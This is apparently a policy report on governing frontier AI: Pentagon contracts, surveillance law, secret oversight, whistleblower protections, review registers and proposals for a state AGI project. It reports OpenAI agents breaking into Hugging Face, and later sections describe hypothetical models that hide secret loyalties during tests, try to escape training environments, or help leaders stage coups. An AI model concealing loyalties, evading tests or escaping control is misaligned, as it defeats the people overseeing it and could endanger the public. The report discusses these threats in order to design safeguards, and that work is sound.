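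Surveillance law has a larger gap. The Fourth Amendment generally requires a warrant for a search, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court applied that rule to a week of location records that police obtained from a phone company. But government agencies buy data from brokers, who collect it from phone apps and advertising networks. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. The Pentagon's intelligence manual defines "publicly available" information to include information that anyone can buy.

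Until recently, a shortage of staff limited what agencies could do with such data. Suppose an analyst needs two hours to turn one person's purchased records into a profile of where they worship, whom they visit and which protests they attend. Profiling a million people would take two million hours, or about a year's work for 1,000 analysts. If a model needs one minute per person, 1,000 copies could finish in less than 17 hours, without any change in the law. This is what Amodei meant about existing law, and Anthropic is right on this point.

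The government can fairly answer that "mass surveillance" is vague. An analyst looking for a foreign spy ring might search millions of messages, including some from Americans, and not know whether the contract allowed it. But "lawful" is not much clearer, because in this field the government's own lawyers often decide what the law means, in opinions that the public can't read. If the department doesn't want to do these things, a carefully drafted ban would barely restrict its work.

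### What other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's order. The excerpts OpenAI published let the department use the company's models for "all lawful purposes" but bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. That restriction mostly restates existing policy, although OpenAI said the contract holds the department to today's rules even if they later change.

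After public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added a stronger surveillance clause in early March. It forbids intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased personal data. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA need a separate agreement to use the models. OpenAI also kept the models on cloud servers, where it can run its own safety filters, and assigned staff with security clearances to the work. According to the Northern District of California, Amodei dismissed these protections as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

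That criticism was fair to the weapons clause but less fair to the later wording on purchased data, which covers the gap that worried Anthropic. The word "intentional" leaves room for argument, and outsiders have seen only excerpts. Still, in the same week that it formally excluded Anthropic, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI that seems to go beyond existing law. It was evidently willing to accept some limits, and may have objected more to Anthropic's manner or to any suggestion that a supplier would approve exceptions.

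Other companies seem to have asked for less. According to press reports, xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, and Google agreed to "any lawful government purpose" in April. Google's contract reportedly says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. Saying that a model should not be used for something is weaker than prohibiting it, and a company without a veto can do little if the customer ignores the statement.

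At the appeals court in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Any supplier could set new red lines when its contract comes up for renewal. Negotiating limits company by company also means that Americans' protection from surveillance depends on which company's model an agency uses.

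### Military exemptions in AI law

Most of the main AI laws leave out military uses, so they do little to fill this gap. The EU AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a public body or a private company runs them. The Act does apply to a system that an army lends to the police for ordinary law enforcement. A company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe must also meet the Act's duties for such models, even if armed forces are among its customers, but the Act doesn't limit what an army does with the model.

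Britain has no general AI statute. Its Ministry of Defence relies on policy, as the Pentagon does, and promises "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that use AI.

American states can't tell the federal armed forces how to operate, and California's SB 53 deliberately avoids trying. A developer that supplies the Pentagon must still have a safety framework for its large models. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so the framework need not address the danger that the Pentagon will use a model lawfully but disastrously, even though military uses are among the most dangerous. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, and it lets companies redact published documents to protect national security.

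Only Congress can set limits that apply to every supplier and to the Pentagon itself. So far it has mostly asked for information. The department must report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and must tell the defence committees when it changes Directive 3000.09. In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped intelligence and law-enforcement agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate never voted on it.

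In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat and former CIA analyst, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from using autonomous weapons to kill without human authorisation, from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and from letting AI launch a nuclear weapon. The first two bans closely resemble the limits that Anthropic refused to give up. As law, they would bind the department whichever model it used, and no supplier could waive them to win a contract. The drafters would also have to settle questions that the negotiators could not, such as whether a person who approves a target every 36 seconds has authorised the strike.

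## How can the public oversee what is kept secret?

Senator Slotkin's limits on military AI would do little if nobody outside the Pentagon could find out whether the Pentagon was obeying them. But security agencies have good reasons to keep enemies from learning what they can do, and AI companies have good reasons to keep rivals from copying their methods. Both can also cite those reasons to hide mistakes.

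Some facts, such as test questions and unfixed software flaws, are dangerous to publish, but it is harmless to publish which official decides whether a model needs a review, what rule the official applies, how long a review may take, and how often the answer is no.

It is harder to decide whether the threshold for a review should be public, but De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have for decades listed encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures so that companies knew their obligations, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Some information also needs to be secret only for a time. Once hospitals have repaired a flaw, there is little reason to hide the test that used it.

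### Who can see what

Several channels already exist for overseeing secret work. The powers below are the American ones.

| Channel | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary congressional committee | Testimony, company papers, agency files; some classified briefings | Witnesses and documents, if the majority votes for a subpoena |
| Intelligence committee | Classified programmes, including the NSA's | The same, plus reports that the law requires from agencies |
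| Secret court | What the government files | Changes to a warrant, or its refusal |
| Inspector general | Most records of one agency | Documents, but not a change of policy |
| Whistleblower | Whatever the job reveals | Nothing |
| Outside evaluator | What the developer or a law allows | Usually nothing |
| Press | Leaks, interviews, public records | Unclassified records, through a freedom-of-information lawsuit |

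Much of this system grew out of a Senate investigation. In December 1974 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on Americans at home, and the Senate set up a committee under Frank Church to investigate. Church's staff had subpoenas and read the agencies' files. They found that the CIA had opened nearly a quarter of a million letters over two decades, and that the NSA had obtained millions of private telegrams. Congress then created permanent intelligence committees and, in 1978, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges rule in secret on spying inside the United States.

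The committees have done well when they had staff and documents, and badly when officials briefed a few members in private. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to the vice president that he felt unable to evaluate the NSA's warrantless surveillance because secrecy rules barred him from consulting staff or a lawyer. The full committee wasn't told about the CIA's harsh interrogation programme until September 2006, about four years after it began and on the same day the president made it public. Committee staff later got access to more than six million pages of CIA records and wrote a damning report, though its summary wasn't published until December 2014. A senator who had to judge the risks of a frontier model from one closed briefing would face the same problem as Rockefeller, on a harder subject.

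The secret court approved about 34,000 surveillance applications and refused 11 between 1979 and 2012. Those figures somewhat understate its scrutiny, because its presiding judge reported that 24% of applications in one three-month period of 2013 had changed substantively during the court's review. A bigger problem than the low refusal rate is that the judges usually hear only the government's side. In 2009 the court learned from the government itself that just 1,935 of the 17,835 phone numbers on an NSA alert list met the standard the court had set. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in applications to monitor Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser whose surveillance judges had approved four times.

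Inspectors general can catch such things because they read the underlying files. But the president can dismiss them, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 at once without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

The press has often informed the public when official channels could not. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden asked the director of national intelligence at a public hearing whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said it did not, or "not wittingly". Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong but couldn't say so. Three months later newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, showing that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. An official privacy board later found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015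 Congress ended the programme, provided for outside lawyers to argue against the government in important cases before the court that oversees surveillance, and required officials to publish that court's significant opinions where possible.

Leaks are a poor substitute for oversight. They depend on one person's judgement and nerve, and can expose things that ought to stay secret. Editors may also delay publication, as the *New York Times* did when it held back its story on warrantless surveillance for about a year after officials objected.

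For AI, this record supports giving a committee technical staff and a right to see files, rather than relying on briefings. The intelligence committees already oversee the NSA, and the law requires agencies to keep them "fully and currently informed". Companies hold most of the evidence about frontier models but have no such duty. An outside evaluator like METR can see some of that evidence, but only if the company agrees, and it couldn't publish what Anthropic redacted.

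### Insiders as a test case

Employees can often see a danger long before any committee does. In 2024 eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group offered few details. That was true, but people can't easily give details when they believe a contract forbids them to speak.

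California's SB 53 partly responds to this problem. It bars frontier developers from using contracts or threats of dismissal to stop certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger. Large developers must also let those employees report anonymously inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the company must update the whistleblower every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share reports and its responses with officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that employers must tell all staff about these rights.

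SB 53 gives its fullest whistleblower protection to few people. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research group LawAI, describes two tiers. The law protects any employee who reports a breach of SB 53. But only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected if they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. For example, an engineer who maintains servers might notice AI agents leaving one another messages where they shouldn't. If that breaks no rule and safety isn't part of the engineer's job, SB 53 may not protect the engineer for reporting it. LawAI adds that the law covers only employment contracts under California law. An earlier draft would have protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

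Europe protects more kinds of whistleblowers but focuses on breaches of the law. Its general whistleblower directive has covered the AI Act since August 2, 2026. In the United States, Republican Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Twenty-two groups later sent a letter backing the bill, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Legisletter's *S. 1792* shows that the bill was still in committee in June 2026.

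| | California's SB 53 | EU directive | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees, with more for safety staff | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants | Current and former employees, contractors |
| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53; catastrophic danger, if they are safety staff | Breaches of the AI Act, including acts that defeat its purpose | Breaches of federal law; serious dangers to the public; security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology |
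| Whom they can tell | The Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, internal investigators | The company, regulators and, in some cases, the public | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers |
| If the employer retaliates | The employee can sue and recover legal fees | The employer must prove the dismissal had another cause | Reinstatement and double back pay |

In 2026, two OpenAI employees reportedly told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats recount the episode, citing the *New York Times*. If the employees had used a formal SB 53 channel,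 the directors should have heard about the warning within a quarter, but the law would not have required anyone to act on it.

At the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

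OpenAI says the three broke clear rules on sensitive information. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) and maintained that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026), but it gave no specifics. Constantin reports that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety group Redwood Research. The company suspected a leak of model designs (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, 2026). It had reason to worry, because police had recently arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A developer that can't control its designs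 also can't protect them from foreign spies, and disappearing messages make it impossible to check afterwards what someone shared.

The three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company and deny leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to the news site *The Information*. Korbak says OpenAI gave only a verbal reason for the firing, which was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and responds, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang was told the reason was opening an executive's email, but says the company had granted that access for recruiting and that IT never acted on a request to remove it. According to the trio's letter of October 8, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI models' behaviour possible to monitor, and was careful to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for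 putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, since the evidence is in OpenAI's files and in messages that may no longer exist. Both could be partly right. The researchers may have broken a rule for good reasons, or OpenAI may have enforced a rule more strictly against people who had become a nuisance. The effect on their colleagues is much the same either way, because staff who don't know exactly what the three did wrong are safest saying less to evaluators about everything.

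SB 53 might not protect the researchers even if their account is true. The statute's text, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lists the people an employee may tell, and the list does not include METR or Redwood. The federal bill has much the same gap. The researchers would probably have to show that they had also reported a danger to a manager or an authority, and that this contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Wang, a programme manager, might also have to prove that her job made her a covered employee. Legislators could close the main gap by protecting staff who answer questions from an evaluator their company has invited.

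The twenty House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due on November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. As members of the minority, they couldn't issue a subpoena, so OpenAI was legally free to ignore them. An independent investigator with access to both sides' records could settle the matter without publishing any model designs.

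### Asking citizens directly

The forms of oversight described so far rely on specialists and politicians, whereas a citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery to represent the population. The members hear from experts, argue in small groups and make recommendations. In the best-known success, the 99 members of Ireland's assembly spent five weekends on abortion in 2016 and 2017, and most favoured a much more liberal law. The government held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters agreed to lift the constitutional ban.

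Assemblies on AI have had much less influence. In early 2024 Belgium, which then held the presidency of the EU's Council, gathered 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI. They presented their conclusions to policymakers, who had no duty to adopt them or explain rejecting them. Sixty people are also too few to measure public opinion, since even a perfectly random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. The case for an assembly is that its members, unlike most survey respondents, have had time to think.

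Companies have tried larger exercises. In 2023 Meta and Stanford University polled 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States before and after they discussed how chatbots should behave. That year Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic used the public's principles to train a test model, which did as well as a comparison model on language and mathematics and showed less social bias. The company didn't adopt that model as its product, but it added one of the public's principles, on disability, to the rules for Claude 3. OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to experiment with similar methods, and in 2025 it revised some of its rules for model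 behaviour after surveying about 1,000 people.

These companies listened, up to a point, but they chose the questions. They asked how a chatbot should talk, but not whether to build a more capable one or how much catastrophic risk to accept. A promise to listen can also fail when the proposals are more expensive to carry out. President Emmanuel Macron promised the 150 members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". Parliament then weakened many of the 149 proposals, and the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

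A citizens' assembly could decide what the public should learn about classified cyber tests, or what chance of a disaster would justify a delay, because those are questions of value and the answers needn't be secret. It couldn't inspect the tests themselves, and its members would need months of training to understand one. For the assembly's recommendations to matter, a government would have to promise beforehand to put them to a vote or to publish its reasons for rejecting each one.

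### Open rules, secret tests

De Mooy accepts that the government may review models before release and keep some technical details secret, but wants developers, customers and members of Congress to be able to answer five questions about the process. The White House's unpublished framework does badly on all five.

| Question | What the public knows | What De Mooy proposes |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model "covered"? | The NSA's director applies a classified cyber test | Published categories of ability, standard of evidence and procedure |
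| How long can a review last, and what then? | Up to 30 days; nothing on extensions or expiry | A maximum period, then release unless officials invoke a specific legal power |
| Who gets early access, and why? | Roughly 100 organisations; no criteria | Published criteria |
| How can a developer challenge a decision? | No known route | Written reasons and an appeal to another authority |
| What will the public learn, and when? | Whatever officials choose to release | Annual figures, reports to Congress, prompt notice of any restriction |

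Each review would end in permission to proceed, permission with conditions, permission to deploy only to a limited group, a time-limited delay while officials gather more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. Officials would have to give written reasons for the outcome, which for GPT-5.6 would have been deployment to a limited group.

The default to release has the same drawback as the deadline in OpenAI's blueprint, because an understaffed agency could run out of time. It is still reasonable if officials have an emergency power and a judge checks their use of it. De Mooy also wants developers to be able to predict, before training ends, whether a model will need a review. A public screen based on computing power would allow that, and the secret test would then decide the cases the screen catches.

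Publishing rules doesn't show whether officials apply them honestly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, so nobody with the right expertise is in a position to catch an error. It proposes using assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that already have security clearances and take no money from developers. Agencies would still make the final decision. Because the Pentagon funds these centres, they are much less independent of it than of AI companies. They could probably catch a technical mistake but might be more reluctant to accuse their sponsor of favouritism.

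The US government has reported the annual number of applications to its secret surveillance court since the court opened, with no obvious harm to its spying. But a count alone can be misleading. The report for 2012 listed 212 applications for business records, and readers could not have guessed that some of them covered the phone records of millions of people. Annual reports on AI should therefore include the number of reviews, how many customers had to wait, and for how long. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might also work out which company a refusal concerned. That is a small drawback, because the company's customers and investors would have good reason to know.

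A register would go further by recording each decision separately. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies and others start a record before they act, covering who supplied the evidence, who challenged it, who decided, whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. The central rule is that a record's content can be classified, but the fact that it exists cannot. A supervisor would read everything, while the public would see a summary naming the person responsible. Any gap would need a stated reason and an end date. The supervisor would keep challengers' names confidential so that junior employees could object without risking their careers.

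If the government had kept such a register in June, the public entry for GPT-5.6 might have given the date of the request, the responsible official, the legal basis (none), the limit of about 20 companies and the date officials withdrew their objection. The press reported almost all of this anyway, but not the official's name. The sealed part would have held the test results and the changes OpenAI made. To stop anyone from rewriting it later without being detected, the government could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the sealed text that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. Years later, an inspector general or a committee could check the text against the hash.

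Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that a record alone makes officials answerable for a decision but doesn't punish or correct anything. De Mooy suggests consequences for an authority that fails to report: a duty to notify an inspector general or Congress, a public log of every waiver, and, if the lapses continue, an expiry date that sends the process back to Congress.

Officials could most easily evade a register by not making a formal decision. The White House denied giving OpenAI any permission to release GPT-5.6, so even an honestly kept register might have had no entry for it. The register would have to include requests as well as orders, at least whenever a company delays or limits a model after officials ask it to.

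## Would government control of AGI development make it safer?

Registers, committees and whistleblower laws make it easier to question the companies that build frontier models, but those companies still do the development. Some people on both the left and the right want the government to own part of the companies or take over development entirely.

### From regulation to a state project

Government control comes in degrees.

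| Arrangement | Who owns the models | Who decides what to train | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private development under regulation | Companies | Companies, within legal limits | California's SB 53; the FRONTIER Act |
| Public stake | Companies, with the government as a shareholder | Companies, unless the shares carry enough votes | Trump's suggestion of June 2026 |
| Defence contract | Companies | Companies, partly to the government's order | The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI and Google |
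| Joint venture | Companies and the government together | Officials and company leaders | Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast |
| State-run project | The government | The president and appointed officials | The Manhattan Project |

In June 2026 President Trump said the federal government might take stakes in leading AI companies. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026) describes a proposed "Public Wealth Fund", to which OpenAI would donate shares, and reports that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further. A stake would give the public some of the profits but not necessarily control, since a shareholder with 10% of the votes can't stop a training run. Owning shares would also give officials a financial reason to approve a profitable release.

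Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) accuses Republicans of hypocrisy for supporting such stakes after years of calling Democrats socialists. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer opposes both government ownership and control, and observes that people call for central management in every technological revolution. Ackerman takes the opposite position in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that oligarchs must not be left in charge of it.

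A president would probably need approval from Congress to nationalise an AGI developer. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so. The Constitution would also require the government to pay the owners. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes a possible alternative in which the president uses the Defense Production Act to direct so much computing power to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The owners would keep their companies, but the companies would lose their most important business. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that this might not work without approval from Congress or the courts.

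Supporters of a state-run effort usually invoke the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a similar programme to acquire AGI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). No such programme is publicly known. The government's Genesis Mission has a different purpose, which is to speed up scientific research with AI. Agencies have committed more than $5 billion to it across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

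### The case for a single project

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a government project in "IV. The Project", a chapter of his June 2024 online manifesto, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading American developers would merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions on chips and power. The project need not mean literal nationalisation, since the companies might have a relationship with the Pentagon like Boeing's. He was mainly making a forecast, but he also thought every alternative was worse.

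As of December 2026, the forecast looks half right. Alarming demonstrations of hacking ability drew in the security agencies, as he expected, but the companies are still separate and competing.

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument for government control is that it would better protect against theft. A company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as an intelligence agency can, or intercept messages from spies trying to recruit them. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer, but adds that a national project would also be hard to secure. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study that found companies might need government help to stop a determined state from stealing their model weights.

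That is a good reason for the government to help with security, but it doesn't show that the government has to own the models. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that officials could provide or require strong security at several companies. Merging the companies' projects would leave fewer places to attack, but attackers would have reason to put more effort into each attempt. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of three companies has an independent 10% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A merged project would be safer if its risk stayed below 27%, but the risk might exceed that if foreign spies concentrated on it.

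The Manhattan Project had guards, remote laboratories and mail censors. Even so, the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy in 1949.

A single project would also end the race between American companies. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause because it didn't want to stop alone. A single project could set one threshold for pausing, with no less careful American rival to overtake it. Forethought accepts this but expects the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside a project can race each other, regulation could slow separate companies too, and competitors have a reason to expose one another's faults.

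Aschenbrenner's other main argument is about responsibility. He would rather trust courts, Congress and officers who refuse illegal orders than the special governance structures of AI companies, which in his view collapsed the first time they were tested. A government project could make it clearer who was in charge than it is now. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at officials' request, the White House denied that it had permitted or forbidden anything. With a single project, Congress could summon its director and voters could blame the president for a disaster, but only if they knew what the project was doing. Aschenbrenner notes that Congress was kept ignorant of the Manhattan Project, and suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

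### What a safer project would need

Hastings-Woodhouse examines how to make a centralised American AGI project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether to centralise development. The study draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. It doesn't report the number of interviews or how far the experts agreed, so its recommendations are better read as one researcher's informed proposals than as a consensus.

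Hastings-Woodhouse announces four priorities for the project's leaders but lists only three: keep assessing how hard it is to control systems smarter than people, stay willing to abandon a rapid build, and plan from the start for what happens once AGI exists. The study's seven safety features are more concrete.

| Safety feature | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Information escalation | Reports at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model shows a listed ability; a protected channel for dissent |
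| Pause protocols | Technical staff can stop a training run; longer pauses need more senior approval; the president can also order a halt |
| Board oversight | Civilian experts with legal power to approve or refuse large training runs and internal uses |
| Audit and risk monitoring | One team checks the safety work; another estimates the chance of catastrophe |
| Geopolitics division | Separate staff track rivals' progress and plan for crises, including a coup inside the project |
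| Verification project | A national laboratory develops ways to check compliance with future treaties |
| Automated research plan | Limits on the authority of AI researchers and on how much they may speed up the work |

Suppose an engineer notices at 3 a.m. that a model in training is trying to break out of its environment. The engineer calls a duty officer, who stops the run. The officer has no contact with the model, in case it has learned to manipulate people. Within an hour, the engineer sends a written justification to the audit and risk teams. If they find the danger credible, the board and a senior official are told within a few more hours. Training resumes only if the technical staff present a safety case and a supermajority of the board accepts it. A saboteur could misuse the first step, but the work would stop for only about an hour unless someone more senior agreed to a longer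 halt.

The board would have much more power than outside reviewers such as METR, which can't delay a model. Hastings-Woodhouse wants its members chosen roughly as the president and Senate choose the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. By law, a president can remove an NRC commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump dismissed one in June 2025 without alleging any of these. A president who wanted to win a race to AGI could put the same pressure on the board.

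The pressure could be intense, since the rules would probably slow the project down. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody can yet write a full safety case for models far more advanced than today's, so pauses would probably be necessary. The study also does not cover the general danger of concentrated power, although that is the main objection to such a project.

### How AI could make a coup easier

Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this dependence on people who can refuse.

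The simplest way for a leader to seize power with AI would be to replace people with AI systems that obey that leader. For example, an army might buy robots in a hurry because a rival is arming. The developers might train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first if the two conflict. If the head of state then ordered the robots to close parliament, they could well do it.

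If most of an AI developer's researchers were AI systems, the chief executive could also tell them to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model would help design its successor and pass on the loyalty, as would each later model, until one was running military equipment. Testers might not detect the loyalty, because the models could hide it during tests.

Alternatively, a few people could keep the most capable models for themselves and use them to hack military systems, design weapons or plan a more conventional seizure of power. They wouldn't need to control the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

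A single national project would make these dangers worse. There would be no rival developer with the skill to detect a hidden loyalty, and the armed forces would depend on one supplier. No competitors would push the project to share its best models. Forethought therefore advises against centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Its 2024 paper had already judged centralisation probably harmful overall, but stressed that this was very uncertain.

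The argument applies to company heads as well as governments. Forethought considers leaders inside AI projects the most likely source of secret loyalties, and Aschenbrenner cites the risk of a coup by a chief executive as a reason for the government to take over AGI development. Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, because one person's decision to release a model could eventually harm millions. But a president already commands an army, prosecutors and intelligence agencies, and so would need less help from AI to seize power than a chief executive would. Merging the leading AI developers into the government would combine those state powers with control of the developers' AI.

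Forethought's safeguards are meant to keep people able to refuse to take part in a coup. Developers would train models to obey the law and to refuse to help with secret loyalties. Independent auditors would examine the training data and code, and a digital fingerprint of the weights would reveal later tampering. The armed forces would buy AI from several developers, and no one person would command enough machines to stage a coup. If a government centralised development anyway, Forethought would prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation. Several companies would sell access to the project's models, and legislators, courts and ideally allied countries would supervise the project.

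Officials may resist some of these safeguards. Forethought wants military AI to refuse illegal orders even if the commander insists they are legal, but the Pentagon has already treated Claude's refusals as a supply-chain risk.

### How strong is the coup argument?

The coup argument, which Forethought published in April 2025, assumes AI much more capable than what existed then. Its most dramatic scenarios also need machines that can replace soldiers, which no country has. But even without them, a president could do a lot of damage by using a large, loyal AI workforce to search citizens' records for minor offences and prosecute only opponents. That would now take thousands of willing officials.

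Human refusal is also less reliable protection than the argument may suggest. Forethought itself counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, even though every soldier was human. AI would probably change the odds of a successful coup most in stable democracies, where soldiers expect one another to refuse.

Exclusive access to advanced AI may be hard to keep. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expects other developers, and eventually open models, to match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. This would make it harder for one group to overpower everyone else, though the post warns that smaller groups could then disrupt a country at a critical moment. The value of a lead depends on how much AI speeds up its own development. If research became ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal 30 months of progress at today's rate. METR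 estimated Anthropic's rate of progress at about twice the earlier rate, so leads are still fairly short. However, a government that merged the developers would be creating exclusive access deliberately.

The plotters would also have to trust their AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong post about Forethought's report, points out that people who seize power through AI would have few humans left to keep the AI in check, so a misaligned system could easily take that power from them. This risk gives a careful plotter a reason to hesitate, but it is also a danger to everyone else.

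Nobody has a good way to estimate the probability of such a coup. The argument still counts heavily against a merger, because merging would remove the competing developers before anyone knew whether the replacement checks worked.

### The fight over atomic energy

The United States has put a dangerous new technology entirely under government control once before. The army ran the Manhattan Project so secretly that Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

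That October, the War Department's peacetime plan reached Congress as the May-Johnson bill. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, testified that only government control could prevent misuse, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Many of the project's scientists objected to the secrecy and to the army's role. Their lobbying led Truman to withdraw his support before the end of November, according to the American Physical Society.

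The May-Johnson bill also provided for civilian control, according to the encyclopedia article *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, though people often remember the debate over the Act as a choice between military and civilian control. The scientists had reason to doubt how much control the civilians would have, because the bill's commissioners would have worked part-time and serving officers could have held the senior full-time posts.

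Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on December 20 that required full-time commissioners and gave the military much less influence. Groves objected to both provisions and to what he saw as weak security, according to Atomic Archive. Congress added a committee through which the armed forces could advise the commission, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. Congress had rejected the earlier bill because it gave the military too much power, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The new Atomic Energy Commission had five civilian members and took over the army's laboratories and factories in January 1947, according to the Nuclear Museum. At first it also kept custody of the bombs, but by the early 1960s presidents had transferred most of them to the armed forces.

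McMahon's original bill emphasized spreading scientific information. Congress shifted the emphasis to secrecy after news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. The final act made nearly all information about nuclear weapons, fissile material and atomic power secret unless the commission chose to release it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret", because the restriction applied as soon as anyone thought of it, even a private researcher with no access to government files.

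Officials soon used secrecy for other purposes. In April 1947 a commission memorandum told staff to classify documents about experiments on humans if publication might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. Secrecy also kept the public out of major decisions, even when civilians made them. In 1949 the commission's scientific advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. The public had heard very little of this argument when Truman decided to go ahead in January 1950.

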